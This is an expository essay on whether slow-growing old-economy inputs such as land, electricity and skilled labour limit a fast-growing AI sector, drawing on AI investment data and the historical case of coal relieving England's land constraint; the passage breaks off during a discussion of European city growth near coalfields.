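# Old-economy resource constraints on a fast-growing new sector

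## What it means for a slow economy to hold back a fast sector

New industries buy most of what they use from older ones. A company that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems needs land, electricity from utilities, copper from mines, and electricians who trained by wiring offices and factories. While the new industry is small, these purchases make little difference to its suppliers. If it keeps growing much faster than they do, its needs must eventually reach the limit of what they can supply. It is less clear whether the suppliers would then stop the new industry's growth, slow it to their own rate, or merely charge more.

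Suppose a sector doubles in size every year and starts out using 2% of the world's supply of some input, and that supply grows by 3% a year. If each unit of the sector's output keeps requiring the same amount of the input, the sector needs about 4% of the supply after one year, 8% after two, 15% after three, 28% after four and 55% after five. Its share after t years is 0.02 × (2/1.03)^t, so it needs the entire supply when t = ln 50 / ln(2/1.03), or after about 5.9 years.

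Faster growth in supply hardly delays the date when the sector would need all of it. That would happen after 5.6 years if supply didn't grow, and after 6.5 years if it grew by 10% a year. Starting from 0.2% of the supply instead of 2% delays the date by only three and a half years. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the sector needs a constant amount of the input per unit of output. If it halved that amount every year, it could go on doubling its output without ever needing more of the input than it did at the start.

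A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year doubles at regular intervals. For a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or roughly 70 divided by the percentage when the rate is small. Doubling takes about 23 years at 3% annual growth, 4.4 years at 17%, and 1.7 years at 50%. A sector that doubled every year would grow more than eight-million-fold in the 23 years that an input growing 3% a year takes to double once.

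### Inputs, prices and rents

The *AI sector* consists of the firms that make and run AI systems, and the chips, data centres and robots they use. It includes, for example, a data centre where Microsoft runs chatbots. The *old economy* is the rest of the economy, which grows more slowly and from which a new sector buys its inputs. It includes the utility that sells power to the data centre and a bakery that buys power from the same utility.

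A *fixed factor* is an input whose quantity nobody can increase, such as a country's land area. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that the fixed amount of land limited the energy supply of every economy before coal. A *slow input* can grow, but more slowly than the sector that needs it. Electricians are an example. Hall (2026) points out in *Bottlenecked*, an analysis for the economics department of the Canadian bank TD, that each one needs four to five years of apprenticeship and training. An input is slow only relative to the sector buying it, so an electricity supply that grows by 3% a year is ample for a sector growing by 2%.

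*Supply elasticity* is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by one per cent. If a 10% rise in the price of copper brings 4% more copper to market, the elasticity is 0.4. For a fixed factor it is zero. For a slow input it depends heavily on the time allowed. A higher price cannot produce a trained electrician this month, but it may well produce many in six years. Gas turbines are also slow to supply. Hall puts global orders at 110 gigawatts by the end of 2025, against a manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70. Until manufacturers enlarge their factories, a buyer who bids more only moves ahead of another buyer in the queue.

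How much a price rise affects a sector depends on the input's *cost share*, the fraction of the sector's total costs spent on that input. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of running a data centre, doubling the electricity price raises the total cost by 10%. If users cannot easily replace the input with something else (economists measure how easily they can by the elasticity of substitution), its cost share rises with its price, and an input that was once minor can come to make up most of the total cost.

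*Scarcity rent* is payment to the owner of an input above what is needed to bring it into use. An electrician who would have taken a job at $40 an hour, but gets $50 because three contractors are bidding, earns $10 an hour in scarcity rent. Hall reports that firms building data centres now offer skilled workers premiums of 20% to 30%. Probably only part of that is rent, since many sites have few tradespeople nearby and some of the premium may pay workers to travel. Rent on a slow input attracts new supply, which tends to reduce the rent, but the owner of a fixed factor can keep collecting rent because the supply cannot grow.

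### Four outcomes of scarcity

When a sector outgrows the supply of an input, the input usually becomes more expensive. That price rise is consistent with at least four outcomes for the sector.

One way a slow economy can hold back a fast sector is by putting a permanent ceiling on its output. Suppose the sector needs land inside the legal boundary of a wine district. Once vines cover all of that land and growers are getting as much as they can from each hectare, the district's output cannot rise, however high buyers bid for the land.

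A slow economy can also hold back a fast sector by lowering its growth rate. Suppose the supply of an input the sector needs grows by 3% a year, and engineers reduce the amount needed per unit of output by 10% a year. A sector that used to double every year, and now uses the whole supply, can then grow by only about 14% a year (1.03 divided by 0.9).

A delay postpones growth but doesn't permanently slow it. Suppose the sector needs transformers, and their makers need two years to open new factories. The sector's output stays flat for those two years and then resumes doubling, so it reaches each later level two years late.

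Finally, the sector may pay more for the input and grow as before. Suppose the input is a metal that accounts for 5% of the sector's costs, and its price doubles, which makes it profitable for miners to dig poorer ore and keep up with demand. The sector's total costs then rise by 5%, and if customers accept the increase, its growth doesn't slow.

The table shows the output of four such sectors. In each, output doubles every year until year 3, and the price of the input has doubled by year 4.

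| Outcome | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ceiling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lower growth rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 12 | 13.7 |
| Delay | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Higher cost | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

A doubled price alone is not enough to tell which row a sector is on. Output figures help, but they are the same for the ceiling and the delay until year 6. Telling the two apart earlier requires finding out whether anyone can make more of the input at the higher price, and how long that would take. Scarcity can also lengthen the *lead time*, the time between ordering something and being able to use it, instead of raising the price. Utilities typically connect large customers in turn, and Hall gives the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, a crowded data-centre market, as seven years.

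Real cases mix the four. Hall expects the AI build-out in the United States to be both slower and more expensive than the companies have announced, and counts only 60% to 70% of the announced spending in TD's forecast of business investment over the next two years. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, comes closer to forecasting a pure delay. In its April 2026 outlook, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency finds that bottlenecks in chips and power equipment make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in relieving those bottlenecks could lead to higher electricity demand after 2030. For the next few years, though, a delay and a lower growth rate would look much the same in the data, because both would mean less capacity than planned, at higher prices.

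### Fast sectors inside slow economies

Whether a slow economy can hold back a fast sector matters most in theories of growth in which the fast sector becomes the whole economy. Economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the past two million years as a succession of three modes: hunting, farming and industry. World output doubled roughly every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and lately about every 15 years under industry. Each faster mode began as a small sector in an economy still growing at the old rate, kept growing at its own rate, and eventually became larger than the rest of the economy. If the next jump in the growth rate were as large as the last two, output would double in about two weeks.

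Farming is the clearest example. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, describes how a few of the world's roughly four million people settled down to farm some 10,000 years ago. Their communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the population. For that to happen, the land and labour the early farmers took from the hunting economy had to last until farming no longer depended on that economy.

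Hanson writes that many processes outgrow the economy around them for a while, but nearly all of them slow down once they are large enough for that economy to constrain them. Takeovers are the rare exceptions. So even on his view, the old economy will probably slow a fast sector picked at random, and anyone who thinks the AI sector is an exception needs to explain why its inputs will not run short before it takes over.

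Hanson's historical fit cannot supply that reason, because it is a curve drawn through estimates of total output and includes no data on soil, fuel or ore. It also rests on two transitions. When Hanson tried the method on data ending in 1900, his preferred version predicted that world output would grow 22-fold over the next century. Output actually grew 37-fold, and the prediction was too low mostly because it put the arrival of the industrial mode about forty years too late. In the historical fit, the change from hunting to farming is sharp, while the change to industry is gradual. Hanson attributes this to hunting and farming competing for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming complemented each other. This suggests that a sector that still needs the old economy may take it over more slowly than one that can displace it.

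Hanson expects another jump in growth because machines could remove one constraint, the slow growth of the workforce. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that more capital is of little use without more workers. If machines could replace almost all human workers, standard growth theory would allow the economy to double every month or so. This argument holds if labour is the only slow input; otherwise, growth would then be limited by the next slowest input, perhaps electricity, copper or permission to build.

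### The size of the AI build-out

Capital expenditure, the money firms put into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, is the most direct measure of how fast the AI sector is buying. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up this spending for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five spent $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and were forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 forecast equals 13.7% of all US private fixed investment and 2.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The ratios for the five firms are rough because the firms spend worldwide and some of the money goes on warehouses and offices.

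Newer counts of capital spending are higher. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and puts their combined plans for the year at $720 to $740 billion. Microsoft had just cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, a small but clear case of delay. The research firm TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies and arrives at $957 billion for 2026, a rise of 106%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Yearly doubling therefore matches TrendForce's figure for 2026, but the firm expects growth to slow to 60% in 2027.

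Data centres' electricity use is growing far more slowly than spending. The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 given in its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Their use rose by 17% that year while world demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. At those rates, they would need all the world's electricity after about 32 years. Use by AI-focused centres grew much faster, by 50%. The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world demand, but this global figure does not show what will happen to electricity prices in the places where they cluster.

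The two growth rates differ for several reasons. Each year's spending adds to an existing stock of data centres, and new servers draw no power until they are switched on. Spending also rises when chips and electricians become more expensive, even if no extra machines are installed. The resources needed per unit of output also change considerably. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, though newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

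The same arithmetic gives a much earlier date for investment than for electricity. If the five firms' spending doubled every year from its 2026 level and total US private fixed investment grew by 3% a year, their spending would equal the total in three years. Nobody forecasts that; Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 implies growth of 44%. In their model, the AI sector still reaches between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030. The model assumes that global investors supply capital elastically at a given rate of return, and it does not include electricity and land as separate inputs. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge a limiting case in which AI and the physical economy are such strong complements that AI-related growth "eventually hits a wall", and they consider the degree of complementarity highly uncertain.

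## The thesis that land limited energy before coal

Land in England before coal is the best-known case of an input that may have held back a whole economy. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2010) calls an economy organic if its food, fuel and most of its raw materials come from plants, and argues that no such economy could keep growing for long. Most historians of the industrial revolution try to explain why growth sped up, but Wrigley focuses on why it then continued when earlier spells of growth had stopped.

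### From sunlight to heat and work

Wrigley starts from the premise that all production and transport use energy, as heat or as mechanical work. A brickmaker needs heat to fire clay, and a ploughman needs something to pull the plough. In an organic economy, heat came from burning wood or charcoal. Work came mostly from the muscles of people and animals, which needed food and fodder. Even at their peak in the early nineteenth century, windmills, watermills and sails supplied at most 3% of the energy used in England and Wales, or about 12% of the energy that did not come from coal.

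Wood, food and fodder all come from plants, which capture very little of the sunlight that falls on them. Wrigley, in *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016), estimates that the sunlight reaching England and Wales in a year carries as much energy as 16 billion tons of coal. If plants captured 0.35% of it, they would store the equivalent of 56 million tons. People could use far less than that, because much of the land was too high, steep or thin-soiled to farm, and part of the ploughland lay fallow each year. By the 1850s English and Welsh miners were digging 65 million tons of coal a year, more than the theoretical maximum of 56 million.

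Much of the energy in food never becomes work. A man needs about 1,500 kilocalories a day just to stay alive. If he eats 2,500, he has 1,000 left for work, and if he eats 3,500, he has 2,000, so 40% more food allows twice as much work. A horse can do about six times as much farm work as a man, but a field that grows its hay cannot grow wheat in the same season.

The last premise is that the supply of land is fixed. If nearly every product needs land, expanding one use must eventually shrink another. Sir Thomas More complained in Tudor times that sheep were eating men, because a flourishing wool trade meant more pasture and less corn. An ironmaster who wanted more charcoal competed with shepherds and corn farmers for the same land.

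### The stationary state

Adam Smith and David Ricardo, writing between the 1770s and the 1810s, also expected growth to end, and they reached that conclusion without using the concept of energy. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Wrigley explains that they thought of production as combining land, labour and capital, of which only land could not increase. A growing population had to farm poorer land or farm the same land more intensively, and in both cases an extra worker eventually added less output than the one before.

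Suppose a farm worker must earn 10 sacks of grain a year to live. On the best land, each worker grows 20 sacks. Once that land is full, farmers hire workers on land that yields 15 sacks each, and later on land that yields 11. A farmer on the poorest land then keeps one sack per worker as profit. Farmers on better land make the same profit, because they bid against each other for the land and its owners collect the difference as scarcity rent. When another worker would grow only 10 sacks, nobody gains by hiring one, so investment and population stop growing.

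Economists call this end point the stationary state. Smith described it as the condition of a country that had acquired its "full complement of riches", where wages and profits would be very low. Ricardo thought the laws of nature made it permanent. Better farming could postpone it, but both men expected growth to stop eventually.

Wrigley restates the argument in terms of energy, which makes it easier to see why the limit applied to industry as well as farming. Iron ore and clay come from underground, but smelting and firing them took heat from wood, which needed land to grow. In these terms, an economy could escape the limit and keep growing if it found sources of heat and mechanical work that did not depend on the current year's plant growth.

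English farming had already done better than Ricardo expected. Wrigley notes that between 1600 and 1800 the population roughly doubled while the country stayed largely self-sufficient in food, with about as many farm workers as before. Land was fixed, but the energy people obtained from it grew slowly. In Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, energy from all sources other than coal rose by 86% between the 1560s and the first decade of the 1800s, or about 0.26% a year, which looks more like a low growth rate than a permanent ceiling. This fits Wrigley's judgement that an organic economy was very unlikely to sustain growth of even 0.5% a year, a rate population growth could easily match.

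Jones (2016), an economic historian who reviewed *The Path to Sustained Growth*, thinks Wrigley's insistence on the limits of organic economies is easily overdone. Older methods stayed in use well into the nineteenth century, and some improved. Wrigley's table supports Jones on this point, since it shows that the energy captured from wind, including by ships' sails, nearly doubled between the 1800s and the 1850s. But the energy from coal quadrupled in the same half-century, from a base more than thirty times as large.

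### A yearly flow and a stock

A wood supplies a roughly constant flow of fuel each year, and an owner who cuts more than grows back soon has less wood to cut. Coal is a stock, the remains of plants that grew over millions of years. Miners can dig ten times as much coal as their grandparents did without taking ten times as much land, because a pit occupies very little of the surface.

A stock of fuel such as coal removes the land limit only while it lasts, and growth in use shortens that time. If a stock would last T years at today's rate of use, but use grows continuously at a rate g, it will last ln(1 + gT)/g years. Coal use in England and Wales grew by about 1.9% a year between the 1560s and the 1850s. At that growth rate, a stock big enough for 1,000 years of constant use would run out in about 160 years.

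The economist W. S. Jevons raised this worry in *The Coal Question* in 1865, and Wrigley shares it, writing that fossil fuels postpone the classical economists' problem without solving it. A long postponement may give people time to find another source of energy, which can be a flow if it is large enough. The historian Paul Warde, in *The organic economy* (2024), estimates that supplying Europe's present energy from plants would require land about 30 times as productive as it was before coal. He looks instead to wind turbines, solar panels and heat pumps, which use the sun's energy without waiting for plants to store it.

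### How much woodland coal replaced

Wrigley measures how far coal released the economy from the land limit by calculating how much woodland would have supplied the same heat. According to the 2010 book, an acre of woodland yields up to two tons of dry wood a year without being depleted, and two tons of dry wood give as much heat as one ton of coal, so one acre replaces one ton of coal a year. English mines produced about 11.2 million tons a year around 1800. Replacing that coal would have taken about 11 million acres, over a third of England's 32 million.

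In 1700 coal output was only 2.2 million tons, and two to three million acres of woodland would have been enough to replace it. That is less than a tenth of England, so the country as a whole could probably still have supplied the wood, but some places would already have struggled. Wrigley estimates that late seventeenth-century London, without coal, would have needed about 1.5 tons of firewood per inhabitant each year, from roughly 1,250 square miles of woodland. The horses that hauled it would have needed more land for fodder.

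The acreage depends heavily on the yield of wood, and Wrigley warned that his first figure might be too low. The 2016 book assumes one ton per acre, which doubles the woodland required. In *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018) consider 0.85 tons the most plausible yield for Britain and use a range of 0.85 to 1.2. Their totals imply that a ton of coal replaces about 3.4 tons of wood, while Wrigley assumes two. The table applies each set of assumptions to English coal output around 1800.

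| Assumptions | Dry wood per acre (tons a year) | Acres to replace one ton of coal | Woodland needed (million acres) | Share of England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrigley, 2010 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 35% |
| Wrigley, 2016 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 70% |
| Theodoridis and colleagues, high yield | 1.2 | 2.9 | 33 | 102% |
| Theodoridis and colleagues, low yield | 0.85 | 4.1 | 46 | 144% |

In every row but the first, wood could not realistically have replaced the coal, because the country also needed land to grow its food. The acreage is best read as a measure of how much energy coal added, not of how much output England would have lost without it. If fuel had stayed expensive, households would have heated fewer rooms, and brewers would have looked for ways to use less of it per barrel. Theodoridis and colleagues similarly argue that without imports, people would probably have wanted a different set of goods.

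Warde argues that people turned to coal because it was cheaper, not because a "timber famine" forced them to. He reasons that a miner could provide more energy than a woodcutter and that coal cost less to carry. Still, prices suggest that firewood was becoming scarce. Between the 1580s and the 1610s, the price one Westminster college paid for a bundle of firewood rose by more than 80%, while the price of coal in London hardly changed. The supply of coal was evidently much more elastic than that of wood.

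Brolin's thesis, *Studies in Earth-system economic history* (2025), gives scarcity a larger role. It estimates how the colder climate of the Little Ice Age affected wood supply and fuel needs in England between 1200 and 1800, and finds shortfalls even after counting coal. This need not contradict Warde, since firewood can become too expensive for many households while plenty of trees are still standing.

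Iron is the most extreme example because it took so much fuel. In the seventeenth century, making a ton of bar iron, from smelting the ore to working the metal, used about 30 tons of dry wood. If woodland had covered 30,000 square miles, about a third of Britain, and yielded one ton per acre each year, it would have supplied 19.2 million tons of wood a year, enough for about 640,000 tons of iron. Wrigley rounds this to 650,000. In the 2010 book he assumed that half of Britain was wooded and that each acre yielded more, and arrived at 1.25 million tons.

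British furnaces produced 1.25 million tons of pig iron a year by the late 1830s and 10 million by the first decade of the twentieth century. Wrigley's comparison is loose, because pig iron is unrefined and takes less fuel to make than bar iron. Estimates for bar iron range from 25 to 50 tons of wood per ton. But even if pig iron needed only 15, making 10 million tons would have taken 150 million acres of woodland at one ton of wood per acre, nearly five times the area of England.

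### Heat first, power later

Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, a third in the 1650s and half by 1700. It overtook firewood in the first half of the seventeenth century, well before anyone built a useful steam engine. The table uses Wrigley's figures, which count food and fodder as energy. For scale, a well-fed adult eats about 4 gigajoules of food a year.

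| Period | Coal's share of energy | Energy per head (gigajoules a year) | Energy per head from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 11% | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| 1700–1709 | 50% | 29.6 | 14.9 |
| 1750–1759 | 61% | 35.1 | 13.7 |
| 1800–1809 | 79% | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| 1850–1859 | 92% | 96.5 | 7.7 |

The last column is perhaps better evidence for the thesis than the acreage. England's population grew more than fivefold between 1561 and 1851, and energy from sources other than coal did not keep up, so it fell per head. Some of that fall came from households replacing firewood with coal. But even if people in the 1850s had burned as much firewood in total as in the 1560s, the final figure would still be under 9 gigajoules. The population might not have grown so much without coal, which weakens this evidence.

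For most of these three centuries coal supplied only heat. Homes probably burned more than half of it until the end of the seventeenth century, and about a third in the early nineteenth. By 1700 brewers, salt boilers, brickmakers, glassmakers and dyers had largely switched to coal. Switching was easiest where a pan or a wall separated the fuel from the product. Ironmasters took many decades longer, because impurities in coal spoiled the metal.

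Steam engines arrived late and at first used only a small share of the coal mined. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which pumped water out of mines in the early eighteenth century, burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, roughly 20 times as much as a Watt engine needed a century later. It was economical only at the pithead, where coal was very cheap. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, Richard Jones's essay on Soft Machines, cites an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of England's coal output by 1800. Wrigley puts their share of British coal at 30% by 1870.

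Coal relieved the land limit on heat long before it relieved the limit on mechanical work. The energy in the fodder that draught animals ate in England and Wales rose by nearly half between the 1800s and the 1850s. Dependence on horses also restricted the supply of coal. Carrying coal overland by horse doubled its price within ten miles of the pit, so it was too expensive in much of the country until canals and railways arrived. A shortage of fodder could therefore limit the switch from firewood to coal.

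The coal industry removed part of this obstacle itself, because coal-fired pumps let miners reach deeper seams and coal-fired locomotives later carried the coal away. But output per miner rose only from about 200 tons a year in the seventeenth century to perhaps 300 in 1851, so the industry grew mainly by employing more miners.

Eric Jones also objects that Wrigley hardly mentions inventors and entrepreneurs, as if new techniques followed automatically from cheap fuel. Wrigley acknowledges leaving out most of the history of science, law and institutions, which he thinks any full account must include. He claims only that growth, whatever had started it, would have stopped without a new source of energy. Economic historians have since tested the importance of coal statistically.

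### Ghost acres

A country can also get round its own land limit by using land elsewhere, which the food scientist Georg Borgström called "ghost acres". In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz estimated that Britain's imports of cotton, sugar and timber around 1830 added 25 to 30 million ghost acres, equal to perhaps half of Britain's usable area, and saved more land than coal did. Most of the total came from raw cotton, much of it grown by enslaved people in the Americas. He based the cotton figure on the pasture Britain would have needed to replace that cotton with wool, which takes about twenty times as much land per ton.

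Theodoridis and colleagues reverse Pomeranz's ranking of imports above coal. They point out that he compared cotton imports in 1830 with coal consumption in 1815, and that coal consumption nearly doubled in between. He also assumed that an acre of woodland yields 1.45 tons a year, which they consider too high for Britain. By their estimate, replacing British coal output in about 1832, some 31 million tonnes, would have taken 90 to 127 million acres of woodland, three to five times Pomeranz's total for imports.

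They also count the land used to produce a much wider range of imports and exports. For crops and animal products they use the land that was actually farmed, so cotton counts as the fields that grew it, not as the pasture needed to replace it with wool. In 1832 the goods Britain imported had taken almost twice as much land to produce as the goods it exported. The largest item was potash, an alkali that North American settlers made from the ash of trees they felled, and that British firms used to bleach cloth and make glass. Since the settlers were mostly clearing the land for farms anyway, attributing all of it to potash probably exaggerates Britain's dependence on land abroad.

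Britain exported growing quantities of iron and cloth, and Theodoridis and colleagues count the woodland that would have been needed to make these goods without coal as exported land. On this measure, Britain had become a net exporter of land by 1849, and by 1870 its exports embodied more than twice as much land as its imports.

The calculation adds real fields to hypothetical woodland, so it cannot settle whether coal or trade mattered more to industrialisation. For example, British farms could not have supplied British mills with cotton at any price, however much land coal had freed. Coal and trade also relieved the land limit in different ways. Imported crops still depend on what a fixed area can grow each year, and countries cannot all be net importers of land at once. Fish eased the pressure without using land. Brolin estimates that, until the mid-eighteenth century, eating seafood saved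 Europe as a whole more land than burning coal did.

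## The evidence on whether coal removed the limit

Wrigley argues that the fixed supply of land held the English economy back and that coal freed it. The first claim could be right and the second wrong, because imported food or better farming might have eased the pressure on land instead. Economists have used centuries of wage and population figures to measure how much land mattered, and mining leases, city sizes and models of a Britain without coal to find out what coal changed.

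### Wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate how much land mattered to English output between 1250 and 1870. In their simplest model, output Y depends on land Z, which is fixed, on the number of workers L, and on productivity A, which covers everything else that lets the same land and workers produce more:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α measures the importance of land. If α is 0.7, then 10% more land would raise output by about 7%, while 10% more workers would raise it by only about 3%. Employers who compete for workers pay them what one more worker adds to output, so the wage W is

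W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

Since Z is fixed, the wage changes only when the number of workers or productivity changes. A one per cent increase in the number of workers lowers the wage by about α per cent, and a one per cent rise in productivity raises it by one per cent. Wages, population and α are therefore enough to calculate how productivity changed.

Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death of 1348 to estimate α, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons that had little to do with wages. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and get an α of 0.70, which means that halving the workforce would raise wages by about 62%. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague.

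England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown between those dates, the same number of people would have earned more. In a fuller version of the model, which adds capital and lets wages affect population growth, estimated productivity growth is zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

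For three centuries, wages moved in the opposite direction to population, as Smith and Ricardo would have expected, which is good evidence that land was scarce enough to matter. Estimates of productivity disagree. The economic historian Gregory Clark built a series from wages, rents and returns on capital, and it implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to an error in the 2010 version of that series, which produced a spurious drop of over 20% around 1540. They estimate that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

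They also find that population pressure on wages built up very slowly. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to make up half its losses. Even modest productivity growth could therefore keep a country well above subsistence for generations. That may be why some much earlier societies, such as ancient Greece and Rome, had long periods of prosperity.

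### Land rents after 1760

Records of both land rents and the capital stock survive for the years after 1760, so Bouscasse and colleagues let the importance of land change in that period. In their model, rents and wages each take a constant share of output as long as land's importance stays the same. If total wages quadruple but total rent only doubles, land has become half as important relative to labour. After 1760 England's workforce and capital grew very fast while rents rose only modestly, so an extra acre must have mattered much less to production than before.

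In the fuller model, α, the exponent on land, fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860. The exponent on capital rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and the one on labour from 0.23 to 0.36. Wages rose in the nineteenth century even though the population was growing rapidly. If land had remained as important as before, this would have required productivity to grow by 16% a decade. Because land became less important, growth of 5% a decade was enough.

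In the same model, if productivity grows at a rate μ, population can grow at μ/α without pushing wages down. The figures for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, 2% a decade and an α of 0.54, give about 0.4% a year, which is close to Wrigley's judgement that an organic economy was very unlikely to sustain growth of 0.5%. Productivity growth of 5% a decade and an α of 0.29 give about 1.7% a year. If α had stayed at 0.54, the faster productivity growth alone would have allowed about 0.9%. On these figures, land lowered the growth rate but would have set a ceiling only if productivity had stopped rising, as it apparently had before 1600.

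The fall in α is more credible than its level. Taken literally, an α of 0.54 means that landowners received 54% of national income, more than twice the wage bill, which seems too high. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that the true share would be lower if labour is a poor substitute for land. With a plausible elasticity of substitution, the simple model's α of 0.70 corresponds to a land share of 46%.

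The estimate does not identify coal as the reason land became less important. Bouscasse and colleagues credit the steam engine, and cite Wrigley, but fuel does not appear in their equations. Anything that let output grow without more English land would lower α in the same way, including grain imports or a shift in spending from food to manufactured goods. Steam can explain little of any fall in α before 1800, when engines burned only about a tenth of England's coal.

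Coal used for heat might have relieved the land limit earlier, but the model could not detect this because it holds α constant until the 1760s. If coal fires were already saving woodland in the seventeenth century, the benefit would appear as productivity growth. Productivity did start to rise around 1600, and coal overtook firewood in the following half-century. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest other causes, including the Reformation, printing and foreign trade, but coal fits the timing about as well. The start date of this growth is uncertain, since the simplest version of the model gives only a 59% probability that it began before 1640.

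### Whether miners could supply enough coal

For coal to relieve the land limit, miners had to be able to dig far more of it without a steep rise in costs. Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, conclude that they could. They argue that coal output grew mainly because demand grew, and that it could have expanded in the same way at any time before 1760. The figures below come from a 2004 draft, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, which covers a shorter period.

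Yearly output from the coalfields of north-east England, which supplied London, grew twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s. Over the same period, the price of coal in London fell from 36 shillings a ton to about 21, at 1860s prices. Cheaper shipping and lower taxes explain this fall, while the real price at the mines rose moderately.

A nearly stable price at the mine has two possible explanations: deeper coal cost little more to dig than shallow coal, or it cost much more but miners kept finding better methods that offset the difference. Output and pithead prices would look the same in both cases, so Clark and Jacks examined the rents that mine operators paid landowners for each ton they dug.

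An expected rise in mining costs should lead to high coal rents long before the costs themselves rise. Suppose a landowner could lease an easily worked seam for a rent of 1 shilling a ton today, or for 2 shillings in ten years because most other mines will by then be deep and expensive. At an interest rate of 4.5%, a shilling earned today grows to only about 1.55 shillings in ten years, so the owner does better by waiting. If many owners wait, coal becomes scarce and its price rises until leasing a good seam today pays as well as holding it.

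Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield where digging a ton cost 4.5 shillings in the 1740s and would cost at least four times as much after 40 years of mining at the same pace. Rent on the easily worked seams there would have been about 42% of the price of coal at Newcastle. In more than 200 actual leases, rent averaged only about 10% of the pithead price and never reached 30%.

Mine owners' attempts to limit competition also suggest that landowners did not expect coal to become much more expensive to dig. The Grand Allies, a group of coal owners, paid other landowners to keep their mines shut, including £300 a year to keep St Anthony's colliery, near the Tyne, out of production from 1734 to 1776. In 1770 they were paying for 11 idle collieries, while 31 were selling coal to London through the Tyne. If landowners had expected digging costs to rise that much, they would have held their seams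 back without payment.

These are strong reasons to think the coal supply was elastic, at least in the north-east after 1740. The simulation rules out a steep rise in costs but provides little evidence about a gentle one, which would have produced lower rents. It also starts after the steam pump arrived. According to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution*, flooding stopped miners from going deeper than about 50 metres until Newcomen built his engine in 1712. The conclusion that output could have grown as much at any earlier time is therefore less convincing for the seventeenth century.

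Landowners' income from coal was never more than about 0.2% of England's national income. Clark and Jacks count these low rents against Wrigley, but low rents show that coal was plentiful, not that it was useless. Wrigley's argument depends on a source of energy that did not run short as its use grew, and the leases suggest that England had one. The leases are harder to reconcile with Pomeranz's argument that Europe needed great technical expertise to exploit its coal.

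Clark and Jacks also estimate that productivity in coal mining grew by only about 0.1% a year between the 1760s and the 1860s, compared with 3.1% in cotton textiles. They calculate that English output in the 1860s would have been just 0.2% lower without any improvement in mining productivity. Richard Jones, in his Soft Machines essay, finds the mining estimate plausible but irrelevant, and argues that what matters is how much cheap coal raised the productivity of the industries that burned it. He is right that the two are separate, because a mine can transform a brickworks without becoming more productive if it can supply ten times as much fuel at the same price.

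### Cities near coalfields

If coal transformed the industries that used it, places with cheap coal should have grown faster once those industries existed. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014) test this with the populations of about 2,150 European cities between 1300 and 1900. They use population because nobody has measured city output that far back. They also lack coal prices for most cities, so they measure how close each one was to the nearest of 124 major coalfields. In Britain and Ireland in the 1840s, where prices are available, coal was generally cheaper in cities nearer a coalfield.

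Fernihough and O'Rourke test whether the gap in size between cities near coal and cities far from it widened after the new uses of coal arrived, mainly coke-fired iron smelting and steam engines. They look at changes over time because cities near coal may always have differed from other cities, for instance in climate or access to the sea, so simply comparing their sizes in 1900 would mean little. They allow each city to have its own permanent advantages and each country to have its own growth in each period. They also allow the effects of other local conditions, such as distance from the Atlantic and how well the soil suited potatoes, to change over time.

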